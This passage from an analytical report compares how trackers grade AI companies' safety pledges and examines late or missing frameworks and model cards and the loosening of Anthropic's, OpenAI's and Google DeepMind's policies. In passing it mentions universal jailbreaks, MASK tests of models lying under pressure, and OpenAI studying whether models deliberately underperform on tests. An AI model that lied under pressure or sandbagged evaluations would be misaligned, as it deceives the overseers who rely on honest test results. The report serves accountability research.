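| xAI | F | 0.65 | 0.45 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.23 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 0.12 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's six domain grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its official score is 2.66. The two differ because the institute rounds each domain average to a letter for publication but calculates the overall score from the unrounded averages. For example, if three reviewers give a company a B, a B- and a C+ in one domain, their average is 2.67, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. If the institute rounds down, it publishes a C+, which a reader would convert to 2.3.

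The institute appears to round down, although it doesn't explain its rounding. All nine official scores are higher than the averages of the published letters, and all nine overall grades in the table are also consistent with rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to the C+ it received. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 for a C+, which may be why the scorecard gives it a C while the accompanying text gives it a C+.

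Rounding also affects one of the main findings, that three companies failed. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, xAI and DeepSeek would each get a D-, still near the bottom, and only Mistral would fail. Because the result depends on rounding, there is good reason to quote the numerical scores instead of the letters.

Unlike the White House scores, these grades record what a group of experts thinks of a company's safety practices, whether or not the company promised them. Only a few of the 37 indicators concern a specific public pledge, such as the Seoul commitments or the G7 reporting scheme. The index does take account of changes to promises, and it criticizes four leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause. But a company that promised very little and did all of it could still fail. OpenAI's 83 percent from Wang and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict its C from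 the Future of Life Institute. The evidence for the two results was also collected about a year and a half apart.

The two methods still rank the companies they both cover in a similar order. On the White House commitments, OpenAI scored one mark more than Anthropic, followed by Google and then Meta. The index has the same order, except that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. The similar rankings are mild evidence that both trackers detect real differences, though they could also mean that both reward companies that publish a lot.

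### How much depends on the reviewers

Expert discretion has a clear advantage over a checklist because a reviewer can notice when a company doesn't act on a policy that looks good on paper. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, scored reasonably well on quality, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing it. Meta would probably have kept the mark under the rules of the White House study.

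Outsiders can't see how the reviewers reached their grades. The institute publishes the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential. A C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half the reviewers gave an A and the other half an F. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so a domain's average may also depend on who was assigned to it.

The index's reviewers also differed on how to treat missing evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation. Wang and colleagues' rule may be harsh, but it applies equally to every company, whereas each of the index's reviewers can decide what missing evidence means.

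The institute doesn't assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. The White House study gave most companies zero for the same kind of secrecy, but the public can't learn from either approach whether the weights are secure.

Another concern is that the index rewards agreement with one of the institute's own policy positions. The institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company might reasonably oppose the ban,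 and it would lose credit for doing so even if it had kept every safety promise it made.

The effect is probably small. Both indicators are among the ten in the information-sharing domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, each would be worth about 0.07 points on the four-point scale, and the pair about 0.13. That couldn't close the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, so the survey indicator could have decided their order.

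The Future of Life Institute chose the reviewers as well as the indicators. It says it selected them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Several are prominent researchers, and some have taken strong public positions. On the index's web page, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor on the panel, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He may well be right, and experts tend to form opinions about their subject. The best test of bias would be to give the same evidence to a panel chosen by another organisation, which the published grading sheets make possible.

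Comparisons between editions also need care. The July 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the previous edition (December 2025) and added two, on serious incidents and military uses of AI. A new reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02, so a very small change in the evidence, the indicators or the panel could have caused the drop.

The most serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that it can't independently verify what companies claim and "must assume official reports are truthful". Wang and colleagues depend even more heavily on company documents because they excluded journalism. In the ten-indicator example, the range of 50 to 90 percent accounts for missing evidence but not false evidence. If one of the five indicators that the company appeared to meet rested on a false statement, the true figure could be as low as 40 percent.

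Relying on disclosure can also penalize honest companies. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its external testing related to its internal use of new models, disclosing that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before such use. The advice is sensible, but a rival with the same practice could have avoided it by leaving the question blank.

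### Reviews without a score

Some trackers report on commitments without scoring them. They may follow a single pledge, such as the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, or ask companies directly what they have done. A year after the first White House commitments, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done to meet each one, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, or public reporting. The later scores broadly agree, though they are based on public documents rather than private replies.

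Companies can also make a reviewer's work easier. Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues praise the format but say that it doesn't show whether Anthropic met their standard. Its main value is that reviewers can see which document the company regards as evidence for each promise, so they are less likely to conclude that a commitment was broken when the evidence was just hard to find.

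The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the accord that technology companies signed in February 2024 to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Because the promise had a natural end point, a reviewer could look back after the elections at what each signatory had done over the whole period. Evidence could still be hidden, though, because a platform's own records would be the main source for how much deceptive content it had found and how quickly it had acted.

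## Promises to publish frameworks and model reports

A promise to publish a document by a set date is among the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the document. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. Companies' promises to publish reports on individual models had no deadlines, and disputes over them have been much messier.

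### Who met the Seoul deadline

A month after the deadline, METR's public list of frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included twelve of the twenty signatories, counting xAI, which had published only a draft. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on the user's device.

| Position in March 2025 | Signatories | Latest known position |
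|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI | Several have revised theirs |
| Draft only | xAI | Final version dated August 2025 |
| Some other document | IBM, Samsung | Not among the twelve METR counted in December 2025 |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | None by December 2025; Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026 |

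Published counts of the failures differ. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name six companies, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight. The two extra companies are almost certainly IBM and Samsung. IBM belongs among the failures because it published a summary of existing practices rather than a framework for severe risks. Samsung is harder to classify because it did publish a safety framework, but AI that fits on a phone is far from the frontier.

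The deadline does seem to have pushed some companies to act. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks and noted that over half had announced theirs that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted the same twelve companies in December that were on METR's list in March, so the 2025 frameworks were almost certainly all published in the first weeks of the year, around the deadline.

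The companies that haven't published a framework have few good excuses. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the deadline, which would explain a late framework but not one still missing ten months later. A company might say that it doesn't build frontier models, the only kind the Seoul text covers, but Z.ai would struggle to make that case. On 16 June 2026 it released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model available at the time. Z.ai could reply that the best closed models were further ahead, but METR's *Published company policies* offers an example framework for "Pre-Frontier AI" that even a company behind the frontier could start from.

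The French company Mistral has signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. Stelling and colleagues explain that the code requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may have read a framework that the public hasn't. The lack of a public document is therefore weak evidence about what Mistral does internally, though a private submission wouldn't keep the Seoul promise to publish.

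When the UK government announced the Seoul pledges, it drew attention to the signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the original sixteen signatories were from these countries: Zhipu AI, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. Of the three, only G42 had published a framework by the end of 2025.

The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen on the content of their frameworks as well as on whether they had one. Its press release of 19 February 2025, published in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), reported that ten companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every component of the pledge. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. METR's list also has six original signatories without a framework for severe risks, so the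 other four companies that fell short had presumably published something that Midas considered incomplete.

Those grades are now out of date for xAI, which has finished its framework, and for Meta, which has written a more detailed one. They still hold for Mistral and Z.ai, which by June 2026 were sixteen months late in publishing theirs. Under the test set out at the start, these two companies have broken their promise, and anyone can establish this without access to their files.

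### xAI's draft and final version

xAI had a document out on time. The file name of the first draft of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) carries the date of the deadline itself, 10 February 2025. In a version dated ten days later, xAI (2025) described it as a first draft that it expected to apply to "future models not currently in development". That left out every version of its Grok chatbot that people were already using, as well as anything then in training. The company said it planned to release an update within three months.

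The draft also lacked real thresholds. It listed tests of dangerous knowledge with "X%" beside each and an example figure in brackets. On a test of practical virology skills, the example was 15 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialities and the best language models scored 35.4 percent. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the example was 30 percent and the best model had reached 35 percent. These figures would have been strict limits if xAI had adopted them, because leading models already exceeded them and the draft treated safeguards as adequate only when scores stayed within the thresholds. But the draft also allowed an exception for models whose expected benefits outweighed the risk on a particular test.

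The law firm Freshfields understood the Seoul pledge to mean that companies would release details of their thresholds before the French summit. Under that interpretation, xAI missed the deadline, even though it had published something.

The final version is dated 20 August 2025, about three months after xAI's own deadline. xAI (2025) adopted two thresholds for deployment. A model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it should give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI dropped the draft's figures for virology and hacking skills. The draft's examples mostly measured a model's capabilities, whereas the new biology and chemistry threshold measures whether a model refuses restricted questions.

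Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's figures on cyber tests, and that xAI then removed those figures in August. This looks bad, but it isn't a breach, because the figures were examples and xAI had said it would choose the real ones later. Still, they were the only public indication of how much hacking ability xAI might consider too much, and the final version included nothing comparable.

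xAI has since replaced that document too. xAI (2025) dated the next version 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect in California, and xAI (2026) dated another 30 June. In its July 2026 index the Future of Life Institute was still listing the August 2025 version as the company's current framework, a reminder that even careful trackers can miss a revision.

### Whether the published frameworks are good enough

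A company could meet the deadline with a document that leaves out most of what it had agreed to include. METR's December 2025 comparison records which of nine common elements each framework contains. Three of these elements bear directly on what the companies promised in Seoul. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities appear in nine frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

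Only six of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and xAI have no conditions for halting development, and Magic has none for halting deployment. Naver and Nvidia each lack capability thresholds and one of the two sets of halting conditions. Cohere has none of the three elements.

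Under the Seoul text, companies could define thresholds by estimated risk or by the strength of their safeguards, so a framework without capability thresholds could still meet the pledge. Omitting a commitment to halt is harder to excuse, because the signatories agreed to set out what they would do if a model crossed a threshold, up to and including not building it.

The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company, mostly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere left out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them immature. That is a respectable scientific position, and Cohere gave its reasons, but it had pledged a framework focused on severe risks, and this one mainly addresses other risks.

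Judgments of Meta's follow-through depend heavily on who is checking. Meta has all three of METR's elements, yet Midas put it among the companies that had not fulfilled the pledge. One weakness in Meta's original framework was that it promised protection against theft only as far as this was "commercially practicable". Someone using a checklist would count this as a security commitment, but a stricter reader would ask what it required once protection became expensive.

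Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the same twelve frameworks in much more detail. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100 percent, with 0 if the framework doesn't mention it, 25 if it addresses it partially and 50 if moderately. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more reviewed everything. They published the reasoning behind all 780 scores.

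| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
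| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median overall score was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning how much harm it is willing to accept and at what probability. Nearly all scored zero on searching for unknown kinds of risk. Seven had no role for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks help companies with their own planning more than they help outsiders hold those companies to account.

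The Seoul signatories never agreed to match the nuclear industry, and the researchers describe their standard as aspirational, so it is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies have already put in writing. A company that adopted the best-scoring existing provision for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions would score 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive position responsible for risk, although creating one requires no new science.

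The ranking deserves less weight than the gaps. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers disclose this, and SaferAI's involvement isn't evidence of favouritism, but a company advised by its future examiners has an advantage. Meta also finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to grading only what a framework commits the company to, and not its research or model cards.

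For the same reason, they accept that their method can overrate a company that writes detailed promises and doesn't follow them. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades for frameworks can't resolve this problem, because they use SaferAI's indicators. The institute also asked companies about implementation, but outsiders have no evidence beyond the companies' own statements. Anthropic and Meta answered that most of what their frameworks describe was in operation. The institute recorded OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress, more than a year after the deadline.

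### Model reports that came late or not at all

A company can publish a framework once and revise it occasionally, but it has to publish a report on each new model. The White House signatories promised one for every significant release within scope. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, companies affirmed a list of best practices that includes publicly reporting their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Neither text sets a deadline, so a company could publish a report six months after releasing the model and arguably keep both promises, even though the report is most useful on the day people start using the model. Three launches in 2025 led to public argument over this gap.

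Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, saying that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of the month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including tests by outsiders.

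Google probably didn't break the wording of its promise, which set no date for publishing a report. But the label "experimental" described Google's plans for the model and didn't restrict who could use it. The public could use the model for three weeks before they could read how Google had tested it. The Seoul signatories had also promised to assess risks before deployment, and a model card published on launch day is the most natural evidence that a company has done so. A late card can describe tests that were done on time, but readers have to trust the company that the tests came before the release.

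OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This is a better defence than Google's because it relies on a limit in the commitments, which cover only frontier models. When GPT-4.1 was released, OpenAI already offered models that were better at difficult reasoning.

But GPT-4.1 was particularly good at programming, and the White House wording left unclear whether a model with one outstanding skill counted. OpenAI also decided itself that the model was out of scope, and without a card, outsiders had less evidence for checking that decision. A one-page note giving the company's reasons and the results of its main safety tests would have taken very little work.

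xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card, while presenting it as one of the best models in the world. It could hardly use OpenAI's defence. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish the results at launch. It eventually issued a model card dated 20 August, the same date as its final framework.

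Stelling and colleagues cite this launch as a failure to follow through, saying that xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. But in the February draft, which was in force at the time, xAI wrote only that it "may publish" several types of information, including benchmark results that it would share with "relevant audiences" upon major releases. Emailing the results to a few researchers would have satisfied that wording. A stronger complaint is that xAI had affirmed at Seoul that it would report publicly on its models. The Seoul text set no deadline, so the six-week delay was clearly a lapse in practice but only arguably a breach of the promise.

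California's SB 53 has since added the deadline these promises lacked, requiring a developer to publish a report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. For launches in the second half of 2026, a model card published three weeks late would therefore be a legal problem as well as an embarrassment. The law doesn't guarantee that the card will be useful, but readers sometimes have another source. For example, CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model.

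Disclosure across the industry appears to have declined, though the trend is hard to measure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores how much AI developers reveal about their models and how they build them. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of that fall is because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time, to make them more demanding. They also had to gather the evidence themselves for six companies that had not prepared a report for the index: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

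IBM came first in the 2025 index, with a score of 95, although METR's list includes no IBM framework for severe risks. The index covers many things that the Seoul pledge doesn't, such as training data, so a company can score well by being open about how it built a model, even if it has published no rule for when it would stop.

### Governments, New Delhi and the Chinese commitments

Governments missed a Seoul deadline too. The 27 nations that agreed to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit had produced none by the time it ended. The hosts had by then shifted the focus, in what the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes as a turn from risk towards opportunity. Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, didn't sign the Paris declaration.

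A government could say that it had agreed only to work on thresholds and that the work was continuing. This is hard to disprove because no single country was responsible for producing a draft. In practice, companies were still setting their own thresholds when SaferAI graded them, and none scored as high as 25 percent for how well it had defined its risk tolerance.

The New Delhi commitments of February 2026 are difficult to judge as kept or broken. Nobody has reported a deadline for them, and they don't require anything as specific as a safety framework. The obvious evidence of follow-through would be new studies of how people use AI and test results across more languages. But in 2025, before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published research on how people use their chatbots, so another such study wouldn't show that the pledge had changed anything. A reviewer would do better to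 record what each signatory published before February 2026 and look for additions.

Chinese companies have a separate set of promises, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments of December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, published them. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have signed them. The companies agreed to evaluate their models for safety and reliability, regularly simulate attacks to test security, and strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

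DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published their own frameworks by June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, and the provisions they did sign concern testing and don't require a published framework, so the lack of one isn't evidence of a broken promise. Checking whether the companies run the tests would mostly require their internal records. Z.ai signed both sets of commitments, so it has the same duty to publish as Anthropic or Google.

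Shanghai AI Laboratory made no promises in Seoul, but it has published more about severe risks than the three Chinese companies that made promises there. It wrote a framework in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and applied it that July in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The laboratory assessed models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. It used "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in February under the same title.

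## How companies revise their safety frameworks

Companies can rewrite their safety frameworks after publishing them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes made its rules stricter, others made them looser, and a few did both. Readers have to compare the versions to know what a company still promises.

### Who can change a framework, and how to tell what changed

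Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can appoint some of the company's directors. The chief executive and the officer also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. So if they find a rule inconvenient to apply, they can propose changing it, although they need the board's agreement.

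Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its safety framework on or before the day it takes effect, and to list the changes in a log at the end of the document. It doesn't promise advance notice, so the public may learn that a rule has been dropped only on the day the change takes effect.

Anthropic (2026) lists every version on a separate web page, with a short explanation of each. It also provides redlines, copies that mark every changed word, for version 2.2 and the small updates after version 3.0, but not for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Version 3.0 was the largest revision. Anthropic describes it in the change log as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation elsewhere. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable. A table showing what happened to each old promise would have been more useful.

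One way to check whether a revision weakens a framework is to ask whether the company may now do something the old version ruled out. Suppose a framework used to require outside testing before release, and now requires much more thorough outside testing within a month after release. The company can now release a model before outsiders have tested it, so the framework is weaker in that respect, even though the testing is better. This check doesn't show whether a change was wise, since some rules should be dropped. It also has to cover definitions, because if a duty applies only to "highly capable" models, narrowing the definition of that phrase weakens the duty even when the duty's own wording stays the same.

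### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it turned on AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. In the two months before the release, Anthropic loosened two rules connected with that level.

The first change came on 31 March, in version 2.1, when Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It could now build a level 3 model without having worked out how to recognize a level 4 one. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic mentioned the dropped promise in the change log at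 the back of the policy. On its web page, it described the update as minor and mentioned only the replacement promise.

The second change, on 14 May, concerned theft by insiders. The level 3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees working for a very capable government, from the attackers it had to cover. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised ones. This counts as a weakening under the test, because Anthropic could now meet its standard without being able to stop a skilled employee, acting alone, from stealing a model's weights.

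Anthropic argued that the old protection didn't match the danger. In its scenarios for biological weapons, harm comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question) was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. It added that few employees could carry out such a theft. The argument about probability is reasonable, but a single thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

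Anthropic disclosed the change in its log, with a redline, and called it "a minor revision, amending a footnote". It didn't mention in the entry that the standard was about to apply to a model for the first time. Given that timing, critics have good reason to ask whether Anthropic would have failed the old standard, but outsiders can't tell because the evidence is in its internal security records.

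### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide list "unilaterally".

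The company must still delay in some circumstances, which depend on what its competitors are doing. The new rules do not settle the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
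| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those rivals' protections | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Rivals are close behind, and at least one is careless or the evidence about them is unclear | To explain its decision in a risk report | No |

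The last case is the most realistic. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Anthropic's chief executive pointed out later that year, and strong evidence about the safety of every competitor would be very hard to get. In that case, Anthropic may now train and release a model whose risks it would once have had to reduce first.

Some people dispute that the old promise was unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by an Anthropic insider, argues that the policy always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it had meant one, and called the change "massive".

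The older text partly supports the insider. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. But this was an exception to a general duty, so if Anthropic didn't know enough about its rivals, it still had to have adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic lacks that knowledge, it has no duty to delay. The critic is therefore right about the size of the change, even though the original promise was less absolute than it sounded.

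Anthropic announced this revision openly, and it was easier to notice than the changes of spring 2025. The company published a post about it on the day it took effect (Anthropic, 2026), and executives explained it to TIME magazine. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause.

Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the overall level of risk and explaining whether the benefits of its models justify it. If the report relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, and people within Anthropic's own governance decide whether each condition is met.

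The other addition was a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic describes as targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Unlike many firmer-sounding promises, the goal had a date and a defined comparison, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

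In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, calls the reports and roadmap valuable but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

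### Smaller revisions since February 2026

By July, Anthropic had updated version 3.0 four times. The table compares it with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Subject | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Effect | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing outside reviewers | Anthropic consults the trust | The trust must approve the choice | Stricter | Yes |
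| Cuts to public risk reports | Anthropic aims to keep them few | It must also disclose that each cut exists | Stricter | Yes |
| Staff who see the uncut report | Everyone with regular clearance | At least 200 employees | Looser | Yes |
| Date the report covers | Publication day | Up to 30 days earlier | Looser | Yes |
| Feedback on drafts | From "separate internal reviewers" | "Comprehensive internal feedback" | Slightly looser | Only as a change in how Anthropic uses feedback |
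| Unreleased models in the report | Those with significant extra risk under any threshold | Those with significant extra risk from misalignment or automated research | Looser | Not spelled out |

The last row shows a change that readers could easily miss if they read the log but not the full text. Two of the thresholds in version 3.0 concern chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 required the risk report to cover any unreleased Anthropic model whose only extra danger was in that area, but version 3.4 doesn't. The log describes changes to the coverage date and to updates on individual models. The narrower rule is defensible because the public can't misuse a model without access to it, though a thief could still steal it.

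The April update made clear that Anthropic remained free to pause in cases its rules didn't cover, and the policy now includes a line that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. The line added no duty, and Anthropic described it as a clarification.

Changes to the definition of "highly capable" had more effect. This definition determines when the first two duties to delay apply. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The wording left open whether a model would qualify if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors kept overall progress level. In July, Anthropic decided that it would not, because steady progress gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic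 may now have to pause in fewer situations.

A section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes the main changes the company had made to its policy since the previous report.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. The new version is looser in at least three ways.

First, OpenAI added an exception clause about competitors, which it described in its announcement. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Before doing so, it must confirm that the level of risk in the world has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause permits something that the trial version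 did not, but outsiders would at least learn when OpenAI used it. Unlike Anthropic's version 3.0, the clause keeps OpenAI's normal requirements in force if OpenAI can't establish what a rival has done.

Second, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger. Under the trial version, it couldn't release a model that still scored "high" in any tracked category after safeguards, and it had already rated several models "medium" for persuasion. After April 2025, a high score for persuasion would no longer block a release. OpenAI announced this change too, and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for product use and model behavior. Those rules can reduce misuse, but they don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must withhold a model.

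Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the third change by comparing the texts. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. The tests were meant to show what a determined attacker, rather than an ordinary user, could get from a model. The 2025 version limited that requirement to models whose weights OpenAI planned to release. Adler pointed out that OpenAI had left this off its own list of changes. He accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, and thought it better to drop a promise than to keep it and not follow it. But he thought OpenAI should have been clearer about dropping this one.

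OpenAI made parts of its framework stricter in the same revision. It gave AI self-improvement its own category, began studying whether models deliberately underperform on tests, and committed to reports on whether its safeguards were sufficient. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute still recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews these decisions.

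### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and announced revisions in February and September 2025. Under the first version, if a model was approaching a dangerous capability before the right protections were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take extra precautions to keep the model from reaching that capability unprotected. The February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, so Google DeepMind could now cite a rival's behaviour as a reason not to apply a safeguard. Anyone comparing the versions could find this condition, but it has no requirement like OpenAI's to announce each use.

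The same revisions extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, which the Future of Life Institute lists as progress. But the institute also asks Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

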